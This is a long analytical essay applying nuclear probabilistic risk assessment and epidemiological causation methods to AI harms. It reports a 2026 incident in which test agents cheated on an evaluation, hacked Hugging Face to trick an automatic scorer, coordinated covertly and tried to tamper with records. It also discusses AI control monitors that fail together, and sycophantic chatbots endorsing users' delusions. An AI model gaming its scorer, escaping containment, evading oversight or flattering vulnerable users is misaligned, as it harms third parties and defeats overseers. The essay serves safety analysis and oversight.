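That is ten times better than the benchmark. But suppose the safeguards share a weakness, so that when the first fails, the second fails half the time:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 a year.

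The figure is now fifty times higher and exceeds the benchmark by a factor of five. Testing the safeguards separately would not have revealed the change, because each is as reliable as before.

Shared weaknesses of this kind are common in real accidents. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when it set fire to some cables. Cables for several safety systems ran close together, so one fire disabled systems that were supposed to back each other up. At Fukushima a single flood knocked out nearly all the emergency generators. Risk analysts now include such common causes, using records of how often similar parts have failed together, but they can only include the ones they think of.

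A full assessment also accounts for uncertainty by giving each failure rate as a range. A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing a value from each range, to produce a range for the result. Further stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

### The first big test

The method's first full use on nuclear power was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the NRC. His team analysed two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. According to the study's summary, accidents at 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a falling meteorite. That comparison left out cancer deaths years after an accident.

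In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis thought the study's method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But the group found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and it couldn't tell whether the estimated accident rate was too high or too low. It also called the summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

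About ten weeks later, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had signaled it to close. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactive material escaped.

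The accident supported Rasmussen's method more than his headline number. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but his team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Lewis's group had told the NRC to take that finding seriously. The team's ranking of dangers was useful even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

The total is easier to check now that power reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents in that time have melted five cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

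| Assumed rate of core damage | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the NRC's benchmark) | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the 1975 study) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

So the record is consistent with the benchmark and slightly at odds with the 1975 figure. It is very hard to reconcile with 1 in 100,000, although analysts have calculated rates about that low for many individual plants. The physicist Suvrat Raju reached a similar conclusion in 2016 using a different statistical method. Defenders can fairly answer that Chernobyl's design would never have got a licence in the West, and that plants have improved since 1979. The United States alone has had one meltdown in more than 4,500 reactor-years, which is consistent with both the benchmark and the 1975 figure.

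The table counts Fukushima once. Counting its three reactors as three independent accidents would give five events, and the chance of that many would fall to about 5% at the benchmark rate and 0.4% at the 1975 rate. Any assessment of the method therefore depends on how linked failures are treated, as does the calculation itself.

### Near misses as evidence

Three accidents provide very little data, so the NRC also counts the occasions when something nearly went wrong. Plants must report a wide range of faults, most of them within 60 days, even when nobody was in danger. For example, they must report when a single cause disables two safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

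Since 1979, following a recommendation from Lewis's group, the NRC has run the more serious reports through its risk models. Its analysts start from the failures that happened and calculate the probability that the rest of the safeguards would have failed. They call an event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC put the chance of core damage from this and related problems at about 6 in 1,000.

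Analysts can estimate an accident rate from near misses, even if no accident has happened. Suppose 100 reactors have 20 near misses over ten years, each with a 1 in 200 chance of ending in core damage. The expected number of accidents is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 in 1,000 reactor-years, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. The estimate still depends on the same models as before, because analysts need them to work out the 1 in 200. But it starts from events that happened, including some that nobody had thought to put in a model.

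The data are of little use if nobody acts on them. In an earlier incident at Davis-Besse, in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they realised what was wrong after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built the reactor urged it to warn other plants, but it had not sent the warning when the same sequence destroyed the core at Three Mile Island.

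*Certified Safe* reported only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, a period with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found more than 15,000 records, from a period of just over three years, of helicopters and airliners passing close to each other there.

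### The 2025 order on the NRC

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months, on the ground that the agency had tried to protect people from remote risks without properly considering the downsides. The order also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. It told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation adds some risk, the same straight-line assumption that the EPA makes for many carcinogens. It reduced the role of the agency's independent committee of safety advisers and asked for thresholds that keep safety assessments to "credible, realistic risks".

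A companion order directed the Department of Energy to authorise some test reactors itself, with the aim of having three running by 4 July 2026. The NRC has also sped up, finishing its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, well ahead of schedule.

A president can't change the Atomic Energy Act by executive order, so the NRC still has to find that each plant provides adequate protection. Under the 1987 ruling, it can't trade that protection off against cost. It can, however, change how much evidence it asks for. There is a good argument for dropping rules that do little, and probabilistic risk assessment is the best tool for finding them. Deciding in advance which risks are credible is more dangerous. In 2008, the owner of Fukushima estimated internally that a tsunami could be more than 15 metres high, but did not treat the estimate as firm enough to build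 for.

### Risk models for AI

Several writers, including Bhardwaj in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, think AI companies could learn from the nuclear industry. A few researchers have tried to apply the industry's risk calculations to AI.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues set out a general method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors work through a checklist of a system's features, such as its abilities, specialist knowledge and what it has access to. For each feature, they trace possible paths to harm in the world, estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is, and record their reasons. The checklist is meant to serve the same purpose as the nuclear engineer's list of initiating events.

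In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its researchers divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. To get these estimates, they asked a panel of experts, and language models playing the part of experts, what a given score on a hacking benchmark implied for each step.

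Suppose, for illustration, that 100 gangs each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected annual loss is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $10 million. If AI brings in 20% more gangs, lets each make 50% more attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the loss becomes 120 × 7.5 × 0.03 × $1 million = $27 million. The marginal risk from AI is therefore $17 million a year. Anyone who disagrees with this estimate can identify which input they would change.

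The weakness is that those numbers rest on expert guesses. If each of the three changed inputs is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the answer could be wrong by a factor of eight. Nuclear analysts can check a valve's failure rate against thousands of valves, but nobody has yet checked whether a 20-point rise on a hacking benchmark raises real attackers' success by the amount the experts guessed.

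### Missing rates, shared weaknesses and attackers

Rasmussen's team also had little data, especially on human error, and had to rely on judgement, so the lack of failure rates for AI is a weaker objection than it seems. AI developers can measure some rates directly, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate when they see no failures. They can't measure how often a model will behave in a way that nobody has seen. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with the software in a plant's control system. They have no agreed way to assign it a failure rate, because software doesn't wear out like a pump. It fails in situations its designers got wrong, and every copy fails in the same way.

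That makes linked failures a bigger worry for AI than for reactors, though this is an inference. A developer might use one model to monitor another. If both were trained on much the same text, a bad argument that misleads one may also mislead the other. Two filters from one company may likewise fail on the same inputs.

A developer can measure whether two monitors fail independently. Suppose each misses 1 attempt in 100. The developer could make 10,000 staged attempts, collect the 100 or so that the first monitor missed, and run the second monitor on them. If the two fail independently, the second should miss about one. If it misses 50, the pair lets through about fifty times as many attempts as the developer would have calculated from their separate miss rates. Developers that publish a combined figure for several layers of defence should publish the result of this test too.

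The risk from attackers is harder to calculate than the risk of equipment failure, because attackers can choose the worst moment to strike and frequencies from past tests don't account for that. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. It deals with attackers separately, by describing the force that a plant must be able to repel and testing the plant with mock attacks. The closest equivalent in AI is red teaming against a specified opponent, such as a skilled group with a month and a fixed budget. The result is a pass or a fail against that opponent, not an estimate of how often such an opponent will appear.

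An AI model that works against its developer would be an attacker with inside access. A single calculated frequency for such a hazard would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Fault and event trees are still worth drawing, because they show which safeguards everything else depends on and which of those nobody has tested.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every step. British nuclear operators must have one, and Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil rigs after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A calculated accident rate may be one piece of evidence among many. The operator chooses the argument and has to defend it, so a gap in the argument counts against the operator.

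Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). They described four arguments a developer could make:

- The model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
- It might be capable, but outside controls would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to try.
- Other AI systems that have earned trust vouch for it.

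The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it gets weaker with every generation of models. Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched the second argument in 2025. In their version, a red team plays a hostile model and tries to beat the controls, much as the NRC's mock attackers do.

Companies have begun to use the approach. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards, and Google has said that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels.

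A safety case can miss serious dangers when its writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called a "lamentable job" in the official review. He found that it had missed the main dangers because its writers assumed that a long record of safe flight meant the aircraft was safe.

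An outside reader might catch such a failure, but only with access to the evidence. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate. If nobody but its author can check a safety case, it meets the burden of proof only formally.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a near miss

The July 2026 break-in began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running inside controls that should have isolated them, but with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the danger. The models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was a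 research prototype that the company never meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying out the attack.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), and wrote that OpenAI removed almost nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026) gives the main figures in a summary of the same name. About 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked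 so that they could trick it.

For the people at Hugging Face this was an accident, but it was also a near miss for loss of control, the much worse outcome that several safeguards are supposed to prevent. The nuclear method is to identify which safeguards failed and which held, though applying it here is an inference. The barriers between the agents and around the test failed, and oversight failed for days. The agents' own aims were part of what held, since they were trying to get a good score and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The original records also survived. Agents tried to tamper with them, but Greenblatt and his co-authors saw no successful change to the originals in the transcripts they had.

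The incident is a clear case of linked failure. Nearly all the activity came from one model, so the agents in the 1,200 separate environments had the same abilities and tendencies, and once they could communicate, the rest could use what one discovered. A calculation that treated the environments as 1,200 independent barriers, and so multiplied one agent's chance of escape by itself, would have greatly underestimated the risk.

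OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. Like the stuck valve of 1977, this was a warning. Under a system like the NRC's, it would have called for a report, because the separation between agents had already failed and only luck determined what they used the boards for.

Nobody can yet take the NRC's next step, which is to calculate how likely a disaster was given what had failed. That calculation requires knowing how strong the remaining safeguards were, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation. The investigation also didn't cover the full extent of the break-in, which continued in OpenAI's own systems after the week that the investigators examined. The reduced safeguards make the calculation harder still, because in ordinary use the same model might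 have been stopped or might have had more opportunities.

A rate also needs a denominator, because one break-in per million hours of agent work is a very different risk from one per billion. The NRC knows how many years the reactors it regulates have run. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent would be hours of work at a given level of access, which developers don't publish.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log all incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own inquiry. This is close to what the NRC does, and it would be cheap compared with almost any other safety measure. It would also close the gap in California's SB 53. If a nuclear plant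 had to report only deaths and injuries, it would not have to report the failures that lead to a meltdown.

### A hazard scale in place of a calculation

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal published on the Washington Sun's website in November, takes the nuclear comparison further than most. It objects that AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous, whereas nuclear sites fall into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards.

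Under the proposal, federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a common scale of AI hazards and the safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to buildings and models while the models are still in development. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

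The resident examiners are the best idea in it. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant, so it doesn't depend entirely on what the owner chooses to report. An examiner at OpenAI with access to the training records might have found the message boards in May.

The hazard scale is less straightforward. The proposal bases it on the Department of Energy's categories, which depend on what could happen if the safeguards failed. A site that could harm people beyond its fence goes in the top category, and one that could harm only those nearby goes in the bottom. The category depends mostly on how much radioactive material the site holds. Because the categories measure hazard rather than risk, they don't require the missing failure rates. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they would have to rate an AI model by testing what it can do, and a model may hide its abilities or gain new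 ones when somebody connects it to better tools.

A scale also wouldn't settle whether the safeguards at each level are good enough. Under a US House bill described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), licensed outside organisations would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists what Britain's rules lack, including a definition of acceptable risk, safety evidence before release and compulsory incident reports. "Acceptable" is as vague as "adequate" was in 1954. The nuclear industry could work with a vague word because its regulator spent decades defining it through rules about pipes, pumps and people, and revised those rules after each disaster or near-disaster.

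## Tracing a harm to a deployed AI system

After a reactor accident, investigators can usually work out which parts failed and in what order. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot contributed to somebody's delusions or suicide, because both have many possible causes and occurred long before chatbots existed. Epidemiologists had the same difficulty linking illness to tobacco and factory dust.

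### Hill's nine viewpoints

The classic account of how to judge whether an exposure causes an illness is *The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture by the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to link smoking to lung cancer. Hill suggested that when an illness is more common among people exposed to something, and chance can't explain the difference, researchers should look at the link from nine viewpoints before calling the exposure a cause.

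| Viewpoint | What to ask | Hill's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among exposed people? | Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find the link in different ways? | 29 studies that looked back from the disease and 7 that followed people forward all linked smoking to lung cancer. |
| Specificity | Does the excess appear only in certain people and certain harms? | At a Welsh nickel refinery, 16 men died of lung cancer where national rates predicted one. Deaths from most other cancers were normal. |
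| Temporality | Which came first? | A job may seem to promote tuberculosis if people who already have it tend to choose that work. |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Yearly lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors rose from 0.07 in non-smokers to 0.57, 1.39 and 2.27 as daily cigarettes increased. |
| Plausibility | Does a known mechanism explain it? | Chimney sweeps had very high rates of scrotal cancer long before anyone knew why. |
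| Coherence | Does it fit the other known facts? | Lung cancer had become more common as smoking had. |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | The refinery changed its works in 1923, and no man who joined later developed nasal cancer. |
| Analogy | Does something similar cause similar harm? | After thalidomide, Hill would have accepted slighter evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy. |

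*The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes teachers for still presenting Hill's nine viewpoints as a checklist, which he never claimed they were. He said that none of them could settle whether a relationship was causal, and that none was essential. Later epidemiologists usually make an exception for temporality, since a cause has to come before its effect. The viewpoints help investigators judge whether any other explanation is at least as likely as cause and effect.

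### Reports of delusions and suicide

One serious harm attributed to deployed AI is that heavy chatbot use worsens delusions or suicidal behaviour. A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses the term "AI delusions" instead, because psychosis also involves hallucinations and disordered thinking.

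Doctors have described individual cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Over the previous three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had not slept at all for a week, and either can contribute to such symptoms.

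Other cases have similar complications. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes the case of a 26-year-old woman who became preoccupied with "digitally resurrecting" a dead sibling through a chatbot. Before that, she had been short of sleep for 36 hours and had resumed taking stimulants. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), the chatbot supported a man's delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on the episode, as the title indicates.

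Psychosis and suicide, unlike voice-cloning fraud, often occur without AI, so a single case in a chatbot user is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. Chat logs are still valuable as a record of what the chatbot wrote, but they don't show what would have happened without it.

The largest collection of reports comes from The Human Line Project, a support group that invited people to describe harm in a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts, about half of them from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians who read the accounts found delusions in 102, and in 50 of these the chatbot had apparently endorsed the belief. Four accounts described a death by suicide.

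Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o had made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. The timing suggests that the update may have contributed to the harms, but the dates could also cluster because the reporting form opened in August 2025 and people are more likely to report recent events. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early warning signal that can't show how common the harm is or what caused it.

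### Counting cases

Hospital records don't depend on people choosing to report harm. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened a psychosis. In 18 of these patients, the chatbot had apparently amplified existing symptoms. It had apparently set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people, although 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

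Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, in a little under 60% of the period studied. But chatbot use was growing quickly and doctors were learning to ask about it, which could also explain the higher rate.

A Danish team similarly searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. They also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to understand their symptoms or for company. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, thinks many more harmful cases went unrecorded. He also says that the study doesn't demonstrate a direct causal link.

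OpenAI's figures are much larger. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports the company's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

Those numbers show how many people in crisis a chatbot talks to, which is a good reason to make it respond well to them, but not that it made anybody worse. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300, so a service with 800 million users would have many mentally ill users even if it had no effect on anyone's health. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but this means little because the first is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and the second is a share of ordinary users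 in one week.

### Do distressed people seek out chatbots?

None of these counts has a comparison group. Surveys do, but most of them can't show whether the AI use or the harm came first. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025. About 32% of those who used AI daily had at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and similar factors, daily users' odds of depression were 29% higher. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit AI causing depression and depression leading people to use AI equally well.

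Epidemiologists call the second possibility reverse causation. It is a particular danger with psychosis, which often begins with months of poor sleep, withdrawal and odd ideas before a diagnosis. Someone in that state may well talk to a chatbot all night. Heavy use would then come before the diagnosis without having caused the illness. Hill gave a similar example, in which the early stages of a disease change what people eat and the diet then looks like the cause.

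The resulting error can be very large. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 are in the early stage of a psychotic illness, that 20% of them will have a breakdown within a year, and that nobody else will. Half of these 1,000 use chatbots heavily, compared with 10% of everyone else, but chatbots have no effect on anyone's risk of a breakdown.

| | People | Breakdowns | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
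| Heavy users | 500 + 9,900 = 10,400 | 100 | 0.96% |
| Everyone else | 500 + 89,100 = 89,600 | 100 | 0.11% |

Heavy users would have breakdowns at nearly nine times the rate of other people, a link almost as strong as the one between smoking and lung cancer. Hill thought that a very strong link was hard to attribute to a hidden cause, because that cause would have to be so closely tied to smoking that researchers should easily detect it. But early psychosis could be that closely tied to chatbot use and still be very hard to detect.

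Following people over time helps show whether AI use comes before a harm or after it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who increased their use of chatbots for company later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, suggests that people may be caught in a loop, turning to AI because they are lonely and then becoming lonelier. In a study of Chinese adolescents described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, anxiety and depression predicted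 later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Use at the start had no significant direct link to later well-being. They found a small indirect link, in which early heavy users tended to remain heavy users, spent less time with other people and felt worse. But they measured later use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so feeling low may have led people to stay at home and talk to a chatbot.

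These studies measured loneliness, depression and general well-being. A similar study of delusions would have to record people's symptoms before they became heavy users and keep recording them afterwards.

### What the trials measured

Random assignment addresses reverse causation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Each condition combined one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or open).

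People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the result most relevant to heavy use, but participants chose how long to talk instead of being assigned a time at random, so lonely people may have talked more. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the season could explain the fall.

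The randomized comparisons were between types of chatbot. At average levels of use, people with a voice chatbot were a little less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. Average use was about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, far less than the all-night conversations in the case reports.

A smaller trial did have a group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of using Replika, a companion chatbot, with three weeks of playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. In another trial, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a chatbot designed for therapy improved compared with those on a waiting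 list.

The OpenAI and MIT trial did not have delusions or suicidal behaviour among its main outcomes, and it was far too small to study them. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a group of 981 people would include less than one person with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose that 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year, and that heavy chatbot use doubles this. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each half of a trial would need about

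7.84 × (0.00025 + 0.0005) ÷ (0.0005 − 0.00025)² ≈ 94,000 people

for a year, or 188,000 people altogether. (The 7.84 reflects the 80% chance and the usual 5% threshold.)

No university could run that trial, and no ethics committee would let it push people into heavy use. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users could randomly give some of them a version that is quicker to challenge odd beliefs, then count crises in both groups. This suggestion is an inference from the numbers above. Companies already compare product versions by random assignment.

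### The nine viewpoints applied

Hill's lecture was about diseases and workplaces, so applying it to chatbots is an inference, as are these conclusions about delusions and suicidal behaviour.

| Viewpoint | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Can't yet judge | No study here compares rates of delusions or suicide in heavy users and similar non-users. |
| Consistency | Not met | Reports from several countries agree, but they are all collections of cases with the same weakness. |
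| Specificity | Not met | The alleged harms range from mania to eating disorders, and all have many other causes. |
| Temporality | Can't yet judge | Heavy use often comes before a crisis, but perhaps not before the first symptoms. |
| Gradient | Can't yet judge | Nobody has measured delusions at different levels of use. In Perlis's survey, people who used AI several times a day were no more depressed than people who used it once a day. |
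| Plausibility | Met | Chatbots do endorse delusions, and there is a reasonable account of how that could make them worse. |
| Coherence | Can't yet judge | A large effect should appear in national figures for psychosis, but a small one would not. |
| Experiment | Can't yet judge | The trials studied loneliness and dependence, mostly at low levels of use. |
| Analogy | Met | Psychiatrists have long known that one person can take on another's delusion. |

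The proposed mechanism is fairly convincing. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a vulnerable user voices a strange idea and a sycophantic chatbot agrees, perhaps adding invented facts. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes people gradually becoming delusional or suicidal over days or weeks of such exchanges. In simulated conversations cited by Bergson and colleagues, GPT-4o did particularly badly in long exchanges, and a later OpenAI model was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

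Plausibility alone is weak support, as shown by the heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but killed patients. Part of the pattern also has a rival explanation. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for more than a century. Some patients who now believe that a chatbot is conscious might once have believed that a satellite was watching them. The older cases are an imperfect guide, though, because a satellite, unlike a chatbot, could not reply and agree with the patient.

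It is reasonable to believe that chatbots have made some people's delusions worse, because in the logs their replies push a patient further into a false belief. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people is much thinner. There is no good evidence yet of how often either happens. IARC would probably classify the human evidence as "inadequate".

### Why AI strains the method

Better studies would close some of these gaps, but not all. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI now affects health on a scale that calls for population studies, and explains why those studies will be difficult.

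Exposure to an AI system is hard to define. A researcher can measure smoking by counting cigarettes, but an hour with a chatbot might be spent on spreadsheets or on a conversation about suicide. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between how often they used AI and symptoms of depression, but it did find links with what they used it for. Searching for information and translating were associated with slightly fewer symptoms, and companionship, writing help and programming with slightly more.

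The exposure also differs from person to person. Two cigarettes of the same brand are nearly identical, but a chatbot adapts its answers to each user and may remember earlier conversations, so two people who use the same product for an hour a day can have very different experiences. Companies also change their models during a study.

AI can also affect people who don't use it. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is what people do with AI themselves, and ambient exposure is what reaches them anyway, through news feeds, hospital software or other people's use. Most methods for comparing two groups assume that one person's exposure doesn't affect anyone else. Suppose AI raised the yearly rate of some illness from 10 to 20 per 100,000 among users, and from 10 to 15 among non-users who read what the users posted. Comparing the two groups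 would show a rate only a third higher among users, even though AI had doubled the users' rate.

They illustrate their approach with a study of depression that nobody has yet carried out. Researchers would recruit people aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression, and track their chatbot use for 12 months by asking them and logging it on their phones. They would count new episodes of depression using a standard questionnaire or a doctor's diagnosis. They would also record earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships, to compare teenagers who were otherwise alike.

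This design is much better than a single survey. Excluding people with a diagnosis removes the most obvious reverse causation, but it leaves in teenagers whose depression has begun and gone unnoticed, a problem Parikh and colleagues list. They also point out that a teenager who talks to a chatbot for three hours isn't sleeping or seeing friends in that time, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of what it replaced.

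Researchers can avoid reverse causation by studying changes that users didn't choose. When a company alters its safety filters for everyone on the same day, no user's illness caused the change. Parikh and colleagues recommend looking for such natural experiments. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an obvious candidate because OpenAI withdrew it within days, so researchers could compare signs of crisis before, during and after it. But OpenAI holds the records, and researchers can't force it to share them. Parikh and colleagues want compulsory data sharing for AI and registries like those that collect reports of drugs' side effects.

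Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, uses "epidemiology" in a quite different sense. His framework is for professionals who consult AI at work, such as doctors or loan officers. A second AI model would record each exchange in eight standard fields, including what the expert asked, what the AI recommended, and how well the answer fitted official policy and the evidence. An institution could then see where its AI tends to give bad advice, without knowing how the model works inside.

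Tempest-Walters tried the scoring on 19 invented rheumatology cases. When the judging model scored the same answers twice, its policy scores matched 84% of the time and its evidence scores 81%. But it rated specialists' plans slightly lower on evidence than GPT-4's, apparently because the specialists explained themselves briefly and drew on research outside the guideline. A score can therefore be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Tempest-Walters calls the framework analogous to epidemiology, not a form of it, and has not yet tested whether low scores are associated with harm to anyone. The framework would also miss private conversations with a chatbot, because no expert is there to object.

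### What a court asks

When someone sues over a harmful product, American courts usually ask whether such a product can cause this kind of harm (general causation) and whether it did so in this case (specific causation). The person suing must prove that each kind of causation is more likely than not.

Hill's viewpoints address only the general question. Knowing that smoking causes lung cancer doesn't establish that it caused a particular smoker's cancer, because some non-smokers get the disease too. Some courts bridge the gap with arithmetic. If exposed people suffer a harm at R times the normal rate, and the exposure is the reason, then the share of their cases due to the exposure is

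(R − 1) ÷ R.

For lung cancer in smokers, with R at about 10, this is 90%. It passes 50%, and so becomes more likely than not, only when R is above 2. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, the ratio for depression in daily AI users was 32.0 ÷ 25.9, or about 1.24. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would account for only about 19% of the depression among daily users, so the survey couldn't win any one user's case. (Applying the formula to their survey is an inference.)

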